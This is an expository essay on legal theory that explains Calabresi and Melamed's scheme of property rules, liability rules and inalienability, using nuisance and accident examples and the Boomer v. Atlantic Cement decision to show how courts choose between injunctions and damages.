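# Property rules, liability rules and inalienability in protecting people against risk

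## What do property rules, liability rules and inalienability protect, and how?

Property rules, liability rules and inalienability rules are three ways a legal system can protect one person's interests against another's. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take or damage what a person holds needs that person's consent, at a price the person accepts. Under a liability rule, others may do so without consent if they pay a sum that a court or other public body sets. An inalienability rule forbids or restricts the exchange even when both buyer and seller are willing.

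The scheme comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* by Calabresi and Melamed (1972), which tries to treat property law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as careless injury) with a single set of ideas. Guido Calabresi was a Yale professor who had spent the 1960s applying economics to accident law, and Douglas Melamed was a law student when he began working on the article with him. Kennedy and Fisher recount in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (2006) that the editors of the *Harvard Law Review* almost rejected the article and accepted it only after Calabresi explained it to them in person. In *Property Rules and Liability Rules* (1995), Krier and Schwab counted 388 articles that had cited it by August 1995, using a database they knew was incomplete.

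### First who prevails, then how

An entitlement is a claim to prevail when two people's interests conflict, as when one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence. Calabresi and Melamed put the decision about who gets the entitlement first because no society can avoid it. If the state favours neither side, the stronger one wins. Even leaving a loss where it falls is a decision. When a driver injures someone and owes nothing, the state has given the driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will step in if the victim's friends try to collect by force. A society with no rule about a dangerous activity has therefore entitled the risk-imposer, the person or firm whose activity exposes others to possible harm, to carry on.

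Officials then choose how to protect the entitlement, and this choice is largely about who sets the price. Under a property rule, officials decide only who starts out with the entitlement. The holder names a price and can turn down every offer. Under a liability rule, officials also decide what the entitlement is worth, and the holder gets only that amount even if he would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot lawfully sell the entitlement at any price.

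All three rules can apply to the same thing. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a man called Taney owns a house. If his neighbour Marshall wants it, Marshall must buy it on terms Taney accepts (property rule). If the government wants it for a public purpose, it can take the house by eminent domain and pay Taney what officials think it is worth (liability rule). If Taney is drunk or mentally incompetent, he cannot validly sell it to anyone (inalienability). Similarly, a society may forbid a man to sell his kidney and still award him damages when a car accident destroys it. Calabresi later stressed that the rules attach to situations in which entitlements change hands, not to the things themselves, so which rule applies to a body or a piece of property depends on who is doing what to whom.

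If a robber only had to pay for what he took, Calabresi and Melamed argued, every property rule would become a liability rule. A court's valuation only approximates what the owner would have asked, so the robber's willingness to pay it does not show that he values the thing more than the owner does. Criminal punishment therefore adds something to the value of the goods, which they called an "undefinable kicker", to keep people from turning property rules into liability rules at will.

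### One polluter and one neighbour

Most of the literature discusses pollution and nuisance law, which governs how far landowners may annoy or harm their neighbours with smoke, noise or smells. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase noted that American textbooks define conduct as a nuisance only if it is unreasonable, given its usefulness and the harm it does. Economists call such pollution an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who did not agree to it and that the polluter leaves out of his accounts.

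A neighbour who sues over a harmful activity may ask for an injunction, here a court order to stop it, or for damages, a payment for the harm. Damages can be permanent: one payment covers all past and future harm, and the activity may then lawfully continue. Before 1972, legal writers saw three possible outcomes: an injunction, damages without an injunction, or no remedy. Calabresi and Melamed separated the question of who holds the entitlement from the question of how the law protects it, and found a fourth possible outcome.

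| Who holds the entitlement | Property rule (the holder sets the price) | Liability rule (a court sets the price) |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall, the neighbour | **Rule one.** Marshall may enjoin the pollution. Taney can continue only by buying Marshall's consent. | **Rule two.** Taney may pollute but must pay Marshall damages. |
| Taney, the polluter | **Rule three.** Taney may pollute. Marshall can stop him only by buying him out. | **Rule four.** Marshall may stop Taney but must pay him court-set compensation. |

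Suppose Taney's factory burns cheap coal, and the smoke does Marshall $150 of harm a week. Cleaner fuel would cost Taney $100 a week more.

Under rule one, Marshall will not consent for less than $150. Taney will not pay that to save $100, so he buys the cleaner fuel. Under rule two, a court that measures the harm correctly charges Taney $150 a week if he pollutes, so he again switches. But if the court puts the harm at $80, Taney can keep burning cheap coal, pay the $80 and keep $20, while Marshall is left $70 short unless he pays Taney to stop. A property rule avoids this particular danger because no official has to estimate the harm.

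Under rule three, Taney owes nothing and Marshall is the one who pays. He offers Taney between $100 and $150 to stop the smoke, which leaves both better off. Under rule four, Marshall doesn't have to negotiate. The court finds that stopping costs Taney $100, Marshall pays him that amount, and Taney must stop even if he would have held out for $140.

Nobody had identified rule four before Calabresi and Melamed, though the Arizona Supreme Court independently reached much the same remedy in the same year, in a dispute over a cattle feedlot. They thought that courts would seldom be able to use the rule and that legislatures and agencies already used it in other forms.

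Inalienability adds a fifth possibility, in which Marshall has a right to clean air and may not sell it to Taney at any price. For completeness, Kennedy and Fisher count a sixth, in which a polluter has a right to pollute that he may not give up. The original article mentioned this possibility in a footnote as something that might seem fanciful. Reasons for forbidding a sale range from harm to third parties to doubts about the seller's judgment.

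### What costless bargaining would settle

In the example, the smoke stopped under all four rules, as long as the court in rules two and four estimated the amounts correctly. If cleaner fuel cost Taney $200 a week instead of $100, the smoke would continue under all four. Under rule one, he would buy Marshall's consent for between $150 and $200. Under rule two, he would pay $150 in damages. Under rules three and four, Marshall would not stop the smoke, because he would have to spend about $200 to prevent $150 of harm.

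Coase is famous for the claim that if bargaining costs nothing, the entitlement ends up with whoever values it most, wherever the law first put it. One of the real cases he argued from was *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which a London confectioner ran two large mortars and pestles, one of which had stood in the same place for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in next door and later built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen, where the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The judges granted an injunction and believed they were settling how people would use the land. On Coase's analysis, they were settling it only if the two men could not bargain cheaply. If the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to accept the noise. If it added less and the confectioner had won the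 case, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

This rests on Coase's view that harm is reciprocal, which many readers resist. Protecting the doctor harms the confectioner, and there would have been no damage if the doctor had built his room elsewhere. In a dispute over noise, this view usefully corrects the habit of asking only how to restrain the one who does the damage. But it concerns costs rather than blame, so a reader can accept it in full and still believe that a person asleep in bed and the owner of the explosives next door are not in the same moral position.

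Bargaining always involves transaction costs, which are everything that hinders a deal both sides would welcome. Coase listed finding the other party, making one's terms known, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that people keep to it, and he called the assumption that all this costs nothing "very unrealistic". Calabresi and Melamed extended the term to imperfect knowledge and people who let others pay for a benefit they will share. They admitted that, with so broad a definition, it is close to a tautology to say that people make all good bargains when there are no transaction costs. The claim is useful because it directs attention to the obstacles. Where these are large, the entitlement tends to stay with whoever first received it.

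The claim also doesn't cover who ends up richer, which depends on the rule. In the first version of the example, Marshall gets clean air for nothing under rule one and pays at least $100 a week for it under rule three. Coase set this aside with the words "questions of equity apart". But wealth can also affect whether the smoke continues, because what people offer depends on what they have. If Marshall is poor, he may be unable to pay $100 a week, and the smoke then continues under rule three. Under rule one, he might have refused $150 to put up with it. Krier and Schwab point out that in such a case nobody can say who values the air most, since each party values it most when he starts out with it. The gap between what a person can pay and what he would accept should be widest when his life is at stake. He can pay no more than he owns to avoid death, but the sum he would demand for accepting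 it has no such limit.

### Grounds for choosing, and a warning

Calabresi and Melamed sorted the reasons for choosing among entitlements into efficiency, distribution and what they called other justice reasons. The same reasons bear on how to protect an entitlement.

An arrangement is efficient in their sense if the winners from any further change could not compensate the losers and still be better off. For accidents, this means minimising the sum of harm and the cost of avoiding it. Harm includes losses that it would seem callous to state in money, such as the loss of a leg. In practice, this favours placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

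Distribution covers both who becomes richer or poorer and the wish that everyone should have at least a minimum of certain goods, such as education and bodily integrity. Calabresi and Melamed conceded that it was hard to know what to put under the last heading, given how broadly they had defined the other two. They kept it because they did not find it "wholly satisfactory" to explain every entitlement by efficiency and distribution.

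They also acknowledged the limits of the model as a whole. The article's subtitle, *One View of the Cathedral*, refers to Monet's many paintings of Rouen Cathedral, all of which one must see to understand the building. They warned that people can mistake a model for a complete picture of its subject and force cases into categories that do not fit. But Kennedy and Fisher report that, to Calabresi's dismay, the large majority of later essays elaborating the scheme asked only which rule was most efficient.

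### Does a liability rule protect a right, or price its violation?

Some philosophers of law deny the scheme's assumption that a liability rule protects the holder of a right. On a familiar view, having a right means having control over something. If Marshall has a right to clean air, but Taney may pollute it whenever he is willing to pay the damages a court sets, then Taney is in control. *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) states this objection most sharply, arguing that for anyone who understands rights as control, a right protected by a liability rule is a contradiction in terms. The objector can grant that the duty to pay deters some takings and keeps the holder's welfare roughly where it was, because on this view the right was supposed to secure control rather than welfare.

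Coleman and Kraus also set out their own position, which disagrees in part with both camps. They argued that calling an interest a right only marks it as special, and that the three rules determine what the holder can demand. A property rule gives the holder a claim to agreement beforehand, a liability rule gives a claim to compensation afterwards, and an inalienability rule gives a claim that the holder cannot sign away. On this account the rules define the right, at least where transfers are concerned, rather than protect one that already exists in full. A person whose entitlement rests on a liability rule alone has therefore had that right fully respected once the money arrives. Whether anyone ought to have such a limited right depends on what legal rights are for, which a definition cannot settle.

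The meaning of the payment remains in dispute. Compensation can make an act legitimate, or it can redress an act that remains wrong. A firm that blasts rock with due care and pays for the cracked walls next door fits the first description. A drunk driver who pays his victim fits the second, because the payment doesn't make it permissible to drive drunk. Coleman (2007), in *Some Reflections on Richard Brooks's "Efficient Performance Hypothesis"*, added an intermediate case, in which a ship's owner uses another man's dock in an emergency and owes for the damage, but the docking is permissible whether or not he pays. The 1986 article had treated the same lawsuit, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, as plausibly a case of payment that makes the act legitimate, so the boundaries are hard to draw even for those who insist on them. Coleman objected that a liability rule in the 1972 sense fits only the blasting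 case and misses the ordinary tort, in which people owe money because they have done wrong.

Coleman argued that the state should not prevent conduct that payment makes legitimate, but may use force against conduct that is wrong regardless of payment.

Calabresi, the scheme's senior author, replied in *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (2014) that a liability rule expresses a collective decision about how readily an entitlement should change hands, and should not be read as a second-best imitation of a market. The sum need not resemble a market price. Juries award punitive damages far above the loss when the community wants to nearly forbid an act without making it a crime. In other cases the law deliberately sets compensation too low. When the authorities near Bologna took his great-uncle's farmland for an airport, they paid only its modest value as farmland, which Calabresi thought might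 reflect a wish to move land away from passive owners. He regretted the word "price" and preferred "assessment". He also granted that people form private expectations around any such rule, including the expectation of redress from whoever injured them, and that something would be lost if the law ignored those expectations.

This answers half of the objection by showing that a liability rule can express disapproval and that people can use one without thinking everything is for sale. But a liability rule does not give the holder a veto. A rich enough Taney can pay a punitive assessment like any other bill, and if the law is meant to forbid the act entirely, damages alone do not express that prohibition.

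### Harm that will probably not happen

Smoke is an easy case in one respect, because Taney knows what he is doing and to whom. Calabresi and Melamed observed that a driver knows only that he is choosing to drive, or to drive fast, and cannot tell which pedestrian he should bargain with. It is also unclear what the two would bargain over. A man who asks $1,000 to accept one chance in a thousand of losing a leg, they noted, may want more than $100,000 for one chance in ten, and more than $1,000,000 to sell the leg outright. If his price rose in proportion to the risk, he would ask exactly $100,000 and $1,000,000, so it rises faster than the risk does. Being exposed to a danger is a different loss from suffering the injury, and a rule that protects people against the injury may give them no say over the exposure.

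Which of these rules should govern an activity that will probably harm nobody but may kill many people, such as running a large dam above a town? Under rule one, every resident would have a veto. Under rule two, the operator could run the dam and would owe damages if it broke, but residents would be compensated only if they survived and the operator could still pay. Under rule three, the town would have to buy the operator out to stop the dam from running. Under rule four, the residents could shut the dam down if they compensated its owner, even though the disaster they feared would probably never have happened. Under an inalienability rule, the residents could not accept the danger even if all of them wanted the electricity.

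## Why do transaction costs favour damages over a right to consent?

A right to consent, which looks like the natural protection for people who live below a dam, lets an entitlement change hands only by voluntary sale. Calabresi and Melamed asked why a society with such rights needs liability rules at all. Their main answer was that voluntary sales often fail even when everyone would gain from them. A public body can then set a price and bring about an exchange that the parties could not arrange themselves.

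### A park worth more than it costs

In Calabresi and Melamed's example, 1,000 people each own one parcel of a tract of land called Guidacres. The neighbouring town has 100,000 citizens, who would pay an average of $100 each to have a park there, or $10 million in all. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, which makes the whole tract worth $8 million to the owners. The park would therefore create $2 million of value, and a price that suits everyone is easy to find. At $9,000 a parcel, each owner gains $1,000 and the average citizen pays $90 for a park worth $100 to him.

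The town may still get no park. Each owner knows that it needs every parcel and may guess that it would pay well over $8,000 for his, so he asks for more. Such an owner is called a holdout. If 501 owners ask for $12,000 and the other 499 ask for $8,000, the total is $10,004,000 and the deal fails. It would also fail if two owners demanded $1.1 million each. The town cannot confidently treat these demands as bluffs, because an owner who truly loves his plot behaves just like one who is trying to get a share of the $2 million.

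Now suppose that the owners are all relatives and agree to accept $8 million. Each citizen's share is $80, but anyone can use the park once it exists. A citizen can therefore free ride by pretending not to care for parks and then enjoying this one for nothing, provided that enough others pay. If more than 20,000 citizens try this, the rest cannot raise $8 million even if they pay the full $100 each.

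A liability rule avoids both difficulties. Officials value the parcels to set the owners' compensation, and estimate what the park is worth to the citizens to set their taxes. If the taxes would exceed the compensation, the town builds the park.

Calabresi and Melamed's argument holds even if bargaining is possible. Suppose the town could spend $1 million to keep out non-payers and $500,000 on advertising and cocktail parties to persuade the owners to reveal their true prices. The park would then cost $9.5 million and still be worth having. But if officials could have valued everything at a cost of less than $1.5 million, the town would have wasted money by creating a market.

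The liability rule also determines who gets the $2 million. If officials pay exactly $8,000 a parcel, the owners are no worse off and the town gets the whole gain. Krier and Schwab thought this was an odd solution to what lawyers call extortion by holdouts. In their example, pollution does a resident $100,000 of harm and would cost the polluter $1 million to avoid. A resident with an injunction might demand most of the $900,000 difference. If a court awards $100,000 in damages instead, the polluter keeps the whole difference, despite having no better claim to it than the resident.

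### Why unanimity fails as numbers grow

Unanimous consent becomes unlikely in large groups even if nobody bluffs. Suppose that each holder of an entitlement agrees to a fair offer with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* holders agree is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 holders and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 holders. For an even chance that all 1,000 agree, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.9993.

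These figures are based on each neighbour deciding independently. In practice, neighbours persuade one another to agree, which makes unanimity more likely. But a person who learns that his signature is essential has a new reason to withhold it, which reduces the chance of unanimity.

The arithmetic applies to both sincere and strategic refusals. Among 1,000 people asked to live below a dam, the ten or so who refuse may include a family whose house is directly below the wall and who would not move for any sum offered. A liability rule overrides that family's refusal along with those of people holding out for more money, because the court does not ask why anyone refused.

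### Ten thousand neighbours and one polluter

Calabresi and Melamed applied the same reasoning to pollution by giving their polluter, Taney, 10,000 neighbours instead of one. To illustrate, suppose his smoke does each neighbour $10 of harm a week, or $100,000 in total. If cleaner fuel would cost him $150,000 a week, the smoke is worth more to him than clean air is to them. Yet under an injunction he would need the consent of all 10,000 to continue, so the smoke will probably stop. Suppose instead that cleaner fuel would cost only $60,000 a week and that Taney has the right to pollute. The neighbours could pay for the fuel at $6 each, but each can hope that the others will pay, so the smoke will probably continue. In both cases, if the court gives the right to the wrong side, bargaining is unlikely to correct the mistake.

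Difficulty in bargaining would not matter if the court knew who could avoid the harm most cheaply, because it could put the burden on that party from the start. Calabresi and Melamed therefore recommended liability rules where bargaining is hard *and* the court is unsure who the cheapest avoider is. Damages then test whether the pollution is worth its cost. If the polluter, Taney, cannot stay in business while paying for the harm he does, the pollution was not worth it. New York's highest court had imposed this remedy on a cement plant in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970). Later writers tended to forget the condition that the court be unsure who the cheapest avoider is. Krier and Schwab found about a dozen articles from 1975 to 1986 that cited Calabresi and Melamed's 1972 article simply for the view that high transaction costs call for damages.

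Sometimes only one side finds it hard to bargain. Suppose Taney could easily buy out his neighbours, but free riding would keep them from buying him out. Calabresi and Melamed advised giving the neighbours the right to stop him, unless the court is sure that they can avoid the harm more cheaply than he can. If that award is a mistake, Taney can correct it by buying the right from them, but they could not correct the opposite mistake by buying him out.

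The same advice can favour a single owner over a crowd. Krier and Schwab borrowed an example about beach access from the legal scholar Mark Kelman. If every member of the public had a right to cross a landowner's property, he could never find them all to buy back their rights. If he has the right to keep them out, he can put up a gate and sell access to one visitor at a time.

A firm that needs the consent of everyone in a valley will probably meet some holdouts. The argument for giving residents a veto assumes that it will meet none. That argument seems to be supported by the fact that, for most hazards, the firm is organised and the people exposed are not. The firm is in a better position if it can choose among several valleys and walk away from a town that asks too much.

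### Buying an arm in advance

The case for damages is even stronger for accidents. If people could be injured only with their consent, a driver, who cannot know in advance whom he will hit, would have to negotiate with everyone along his route before setting out. He would have to buy from each of them the right to cause injuries such as the loss of an arm or a leg. Calabresi and Melamed concluded that such a requirement would end many worthwhile activities.

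After a crash there are only two parties, so the number of people who must agree is no longer an obstacle. But the victim can plausibly say that he would never have sold his arm at the price the driver would have offered, and nobody can prove him wrong. Drivers and victims do settle out of court, largely because a court will set the damages if they don't.

Calabresi and Melamed also considered a scheme that would let people set their own prices without bargaining. Everyone would declare a value for their property, or even their limbs, and pay a tax on that value. Anyone who destroyed the thing would owe the declared sum. The tax would discourage absurdly high figures, and the prospect of losing the thing would discourage low ones. They recognised that having to put a figure on their own limbs would burden people heavily, and not only financially.

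In some accidents, unlike the driver's, the parties can easily bargain beforehand. A lawnmower manufacturer, for example, can offer a discount to buyers who give up the right to sue over an injury. They are already making a contract, so adding this term raises transaction costs very little. The law often forbids such terms, and the reason must be something other than transaction costs.

A dam falls between the car and the lawnmower. Its operator knows years ahead who lives below it and can find their addresses, so he cannot argue, as the driver can, that he had no way of knowing whom to ask. His argument for doing without consent must rest on the number of people and the likelihood of holdouts. It is therefore weak if the valley has three farmhouses and much stronger if it has a city.

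### Twenty lawsuits and no bargains

If the number of parties were the only obstacle to bargaining, two neighbours should find it easy to strike a deal after a lawsuit. The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth tested this in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* (1999), looking at twenty nuisance cases in which a court had awarded one side a right protected by a property rule. Shmueli (2015), in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, reports that Farnsworth chose cases with few apparent obstacles to bargaining, found them in legal databases and interviewed lawyers who had worked on them.

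In none of the twenty cases Farnsworth studied did the parties bargain after judgment, and in most of them nobody tried. None of the lawyers thought the parties would have bargained if the case had gone the other way. They explained that the neighbours had come to hate each other, or did not regard their rights as something to exchange for cash. Their clients saw payment as a bribe. Farnsworth compared it to paying noisy people in a cinema to be quiet, which would seem to concede that they had a right to make noise. Such feelings raise the price the winner would accept and lower the price the loser would offer, until no price suits both.

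The study covered only twenty cases, all of which had gone to appeal. Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison objected that people who fight for that long may be unusually bitter or averse to bargaining. In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth later accepted that much of this might be true. He also allowed that the courts might have given every right to the party who valued it more, leaving nothing to trade. He acknowledged too that the lawyers were only guessing about what would have happened otherwise. The study is therefore good evidence about bitter litigants, but weak evidence about companies or about neighbours who settle early.

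Two field studies that Farnsworth discusses support the same conclusion with evidence from outside lawsuits. John Donohue examined an Illinois programme that offered $500 when an unemployed worker found a job and kept it for four months. The money went to the worker in some cases and to the employer in others. The two could have agreed to split it in either case, but people claimed it far more often when it belonged to the worker. Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, and found that they settled disputes over straying cattle by norms of neighbourliness and did not use the legal rule as a starting point.

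Hostility does not always prevent a deal, though. Shmueli describes Jewish husbands who refuse to grant their wives a religious divorce, which a rabbinical court cannot grant in their place. Some wives sue in a civil court, win damages, and then give up the money in exchange for the divorce. These couples are probably among the most hostile litigants, but the wife still needs something that only her husband can give her, while a neighbour who has won an injunction already has the quiet he sued for.

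If animosity is a transaction cost, Farnsworth's findings are consistent with the theory and show only that transaction costs are higher than they look. But the theory then becomes nearly tautological, a problem Calabresi and Melamed had conceded, because any failure to bargain can count as evidence of a hidden cost. Farnsworth argued in *The Economics of Enmity* (2002) that calling something a transaction cost is a value judgment, because it implies that courts should try to get rid of it or work around it. Nobody wants the expense of tracing 10,000 neighbours, but a person may very much want to have nothing to do with someone who has wronged him.

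The law professor Eric Posner favoured damages where a nuisance has caused hard feelings, because the parties will not bargain over an injunction. Farnsworth thought that courts should usually ignore the hatred and grant the injunction anyway. He argued that some hatred is deserved, and that the fear of provoking it encourages people to treat their neighbours decently. If courts replaced injunctions with damages whenever the parties hated each other, a defendant would also have a reason to make himself hated. Farnsworth allowed exceptions where the hatred offends public policy or would do great harm to third parties.

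Farnsworth has the stronger argument where safety is concerned. A mother who refuses to discuss a price for her child's exposure to danger is exercising the control that a right to consent is meant to give her. If a court treats her refusal as an obstacle to bargaining, it uses that refusal as a reason not to require her consent.

### Courts misjudge prices too

The main objection to the argument for damages is that it assumes courts have perfect information. Polinsky (1980), in *Resolving Nuisance Disputes*, agreed that, under this assumption, damages are the better remedy when there are many litigants and redistributing income among them is costly. When courts lack perfect information, neither remedy is better in general.

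Krier and Schwab based their critique on this point. If a court sets damages too low, as it did for Taney when it valued $150 of harm at $80, the polluter pays and carries on even though stopping would cost less than the harm. If bargaining is too hard, nobody can correct the mistake. An estimate that is too high can likewise shut down a useful activity. Difficulty in bargaining therefore does not by itself show that damages are better. That depends on whether bargaining and its failures cost more than assessing damages and getting them wrong.

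When transaction costs are high, the cost of assessing damages is often high too. The 10,000 neighbours who make it hard for Taney to buy consent also make it hard for a judge to work out what they have lost. People who can hide their true valuations from a buyer can also hide them from a court. Courts usually fall back on market value, which is easier to establish but tends to be too low, because people who value their homes at less than the market price tend to have sold them already. In a 1927 pollution case, Judge Learned Hand refused to accept an owner's valuation of his summer residence because a house fitted out to suit its owner's taste need not be worth what he spent on it. The refusal was sensible, since owners exaggerate, but it excluded any value the house had only to him.

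Krier and Schwab added that damages can keep people from learning to bargain. Suppose a woman buys a plot that she can reach only by crossing her neighbour's land. She could have negotiated for access while she could still decide against buying the plot. If courts routinely let such buyers cross and pay damages, the next buyer has little reason to negotiate first.

Bargaining should cost more than assessing damages where many strangers suffer ordinary losses that have a market price, such as dented cars or trampled crops. A court can value these losses fairly well, but nobody could collect everyone's consent in advance. Where a few known people stand to lose something of personal value, such as the home they grew up in, assessment should cost more, so it makes more sense to require consent. If both costs are low, either rule will do, because the parties can correct a bad decision by trading.

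The operator of a dam above a large town could hardly get every resident's consent, and no court knows how much each resident would demand to live below it. Krier and Schwab saw no general efficiency reason to prefer either damages or a right to consent in such a case. Whoever chooses between them has to decide whether it would be worse for a veto to block a dam worth building or for damages to be so low that the operator builds one that isn't.

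## Why did the court in Boomer v. Atlantic Cement award damages and let the plant run?

In 1970, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, faced this choice over a cement plant. The neighbours in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* had proved that the plant was harming them, and the court's own precedents entitled them to have it stopped. The judges let the plant run because closing it would have cost far more than the neighbours had lost, and they ordered the company to make a single payment for all past and future harm.

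### The plant and its neighbours

Atlantic Cement began production in September 1962 in the Hudson valley, about 11 miles south of Albany. It had spent more than $40 million on one of the largest and most modern cement plants in the world. Dust settled on nearby homes and businesses, and blasting shook them. One neighbour had to scrape cement dust off his windscreen with a razor blade. In 1964, the neighbours sued for damages and an injunction.

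The trial judge, Herzberg (1967), in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*, found that the company had taken every available precaution against dust but had still created a nuisance. He put the loss of use at a total of $535 a month for eight households, ranging from $40 for some homes to $150 for the Kinley family's dairy farm. He awarded damages for the 57 months since the plant had opened, but refused an injunction because of the company's investment, its importance to the local economy and the taxes it paid towards the town's schools. An appeal court upheld the refusal, and Aulisi (1968) also mentioned the area's zoning and the large number of people the company employed.

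Under this ruling, the neighbours could sue again whenever they suffered further harm. To let both sides avoid repeated lawsuits, Herzberg also estimated how much market value each property had permanently lost. The total was $185,000, including $70,000 for the Kinley farm. Any household could take its share and give up future claims if the company agreed within 30 days, but no agreement followed.

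### The rule in Whalen

New York's leading precedent was *Whalen v. Union Bag & Paper* (1913). A pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million was polluting a stream, and a farmer downstream was losing about $100 a year. The Court of Appeals reinstated an unconditional injunction against the mill. *Judicially Licensed Pollution* (Cass, 1970) recounts that the judges feared weighing the farmer's loss against the mill's costs would "deprive the poor litigant of his little property" to benefit the rich. After *Whalen*, a landowner who proved a nuisance and substantial harm could expect an injunction whatever it cost the defendant, which is rule one in Calabresi and Melamed's terms.

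In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, Bergan (1970), writing for a majority of four, accepted that this was New York law and that applying it literally would close the plant at once. By then, Atlantic had invested over $45 million and employed more than 300 people. The court used Herzberg's total of $185,000 for the plaintiffs' permanent losses, though it counted seven plaintiffs and his list had contained eight households. All five judges who took part wanted to avoid immediate closure.

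Some scholars doubt that the decision changed the law as much as Bergan thought. Laycock (2012), in *The Neglected Defense of Undue Hardship*, argues that New York courts, like others, had long refused injunctions that would cost the defendant vastly more than they were worth to the plaintiff. Herzberg had quoted a New York judge who said so in a case about a power company that raised the level of a stream. But the plaintiffs there owned a bare rocky bank and had lost nothing, so Bergan did not regard the case as an exception to *Whalen*.

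### An injunction that lapses on payment

The Court of Appeals told the trial court to grant an injunction and then cancel it once Atlantic had paid permanent damages. Although the order took the form of an injunction, it was a liability rule, because Atlantic could choose whether to pay and keep operating or refuse and close, and the neighbours had no say in that choice.

With the payment, the company also bought a servitude, a burden that stays with the land when the owner sells it. Neither the neighbours nor anyone who later bought their land could sue over the nuisance again. Bergan modelled the order on New York's elevated railway cases of the 1890s, in which the courts let the trains run once the companies had paid adjoining owners for past and permanent injury.

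From then on, the neighbours were in the same position as people under rule three. Atlantic owned the right to send dust onto their land, and they would have to pay for any reduction.

### What the neighbours could have charged

If the court had followed *Whalen* and left the injunction in place, Atlantic would have needed the neighbours' consent to keep the plant running. If Herzberg's valuation was right, the neighbours would have lost by selling that consent for less than $185,000. Atlantic would have gained by paying anything less than its loss from closing. That loss need not equal the $45 million it had invested, because a firm that closes loses its future profits but can sell the site and machinery. If closing would have cost Atlantic $40 million, the two sides could have agreed on any price between $185,000 and $40 million. An even split of the gain would have given the neighbours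 about $20 million, more than 100 times their loss. The court set the price at the bottom of this range, so Atlantic kept the whole gain.

The top of the range is so high only because Herzberg had found that no better dust controls were available. If $2 million of new equipment could have ended the nuisance, the company would have bought it rather than pay the neighbours more than that to give up an injunction.

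It is hard to say how much the neighbours would have demanded if they had won an injunction that could close the plant. Rendleman (2013), in *Rejecting Property Rules-Liability Rules for Boomer's Nuisance Remedy*, thinks that economists exaggerate the danger that winners of injunctions will extort excessive settlements. The neighbours' later claims in court give this view some support. Three households, including the Kinleys, sought a total of $1.47 million, about 3% of what Atlantic had invested. But by then the company could avoid closure by paying whatever the court decided, so those claims may be much lower than what the same people would have demanded with an injunction. Any one of them could also have held out for more, or refused to deal at all, like the litigants in Farnsworth's study.

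### One payment or repeated suits

The lower courts had also let the plant run, but their remedy gave Atlantic a stronger reason to control its dust. At $535 a month, the company would have owed the households about $6,420 a year for as long as the harm continued. A filter that halved the harm would have saved it about $3,210 a year, so one costing $3,000 a year would have been worth installing. After a single permanent payment, the same filter would save Atlantic nothing in damages to these neighbours.

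The two remedies also differ in who bears later changes in the harm. If the plant expands and the dust gets worse, the company pays more under repeated suits, but after a permanent payment the landowners bear the loss. If the dust lessens after a permanent payment, the company has overpaid. A court that sets one payment therefore has to predict the dust and its effect on land values for decades. Herzberg's $185,000 equals about 29 years of his monthly sums. Someone who buys land subject to the servitude should pay less for it, but the lower price makes up only for the harm expected at the time of the sale.

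However, each household would have to keep paying to return to court with new evidence, and a family losing $40 a month might not find this worthwhile. A polluter that expects its neighbours to give up has little reason to buy the filter, even under this remedy.

Bergan thought that the risk of having to pay permanent damages would encourage cement companies to look for better controls. That could be true of a company deciding where to build its next plant or how to design it, but the incentive is gone once a company has paid damages for a plant that is already running. Cass doubted that the incentive would be strong even before payment, because the damages would be small compared with the cost of developing new controls, and the company could deduct the damages from its taxable income.

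Insurance can weaken the incentive further by shifting the bill to an insurer. Atlantic sued two insurers for cover, but a jury found that it had harmed its neighbours intentionally, and its insurance excluded intentional harm (Alexander, 1983, *Atlantic Cement Company, Inc. v. Fidelity & Casualty Company of New York*). An earlier court had found nothing morally culpable in the company's conduct, so the jury presumably meant that Atlantic knew what its plant was doing to its neighbours, not that it wished them harm.

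### The proposal to wait 18 months

Judge Jasen, who dissented, would have granted an injunction that took effect in 18 months unless Atlantic had ended the nuisance by then. He said he did not want to drive the plant out of the area, but he thought letting the company pay amounted to "licensing a continuing wrong" and would remove its incentive to stop. Before it started production, Atlantic had known that the neighbours were there and what its plant would probably do to them.

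He also argued that the court was allowing a private taking. New York's constitution permits the taking of private property for public use if the owner receives just compensation, but doesn't mention taking property for private use. The majority had relied on cases about a gas supply, storm sewers and railways, all of which served the public, whereas Atlantic was polluting for its own profit.

Jasen's claim that the plant brought no public benefit is hard to reconcile with the jobs and taxes that persuaded the lower courts. But if jobs and taxes are enough to show a public benefit, almost any large employer can acquire rights over its neighbours' land. Cass feared that this would put homeowners and small businesses at the mercy of any manufacturer big enough to count as a public benefactor.

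Bergan objected to the delay on practical grounds. No single firm could be expected to solve a problem that cement makers had everywhere, certainly not within 18 months. When the time ran out, Atlantic would show that it had tried and ask for an extension, and a court would find it hard to close one plant for failing to do what the whole industry could not. Atlantic would meanwhile be under pressure to settle to avoid closure, and a settlement might not reduce the pollution. Bergan believed that controlling air pollution required research, public money and regional regulation, which a lawsuit between a company and a few landowners could not provide.

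Later events give Jasen some support. By 1971, Atlantic had switched its main fuel from coal to oil, added a spray system to its conveyors and replaced one set of dust collectors with a bag-type collector, at a total cost of $1.6 million. Better controls could evidently be found within a few years, even though, according to Herzberg, the plant had already been fitted with the most efficient devices available. But the neighbours testified that conditions had not changed, so the improvements might not have satisfied Jasen's injunction. It is also unclear whether the lawsuit prompted the improvements, because they cost more than eight times Herzberg's estimate of the neighbours' permanent loss.

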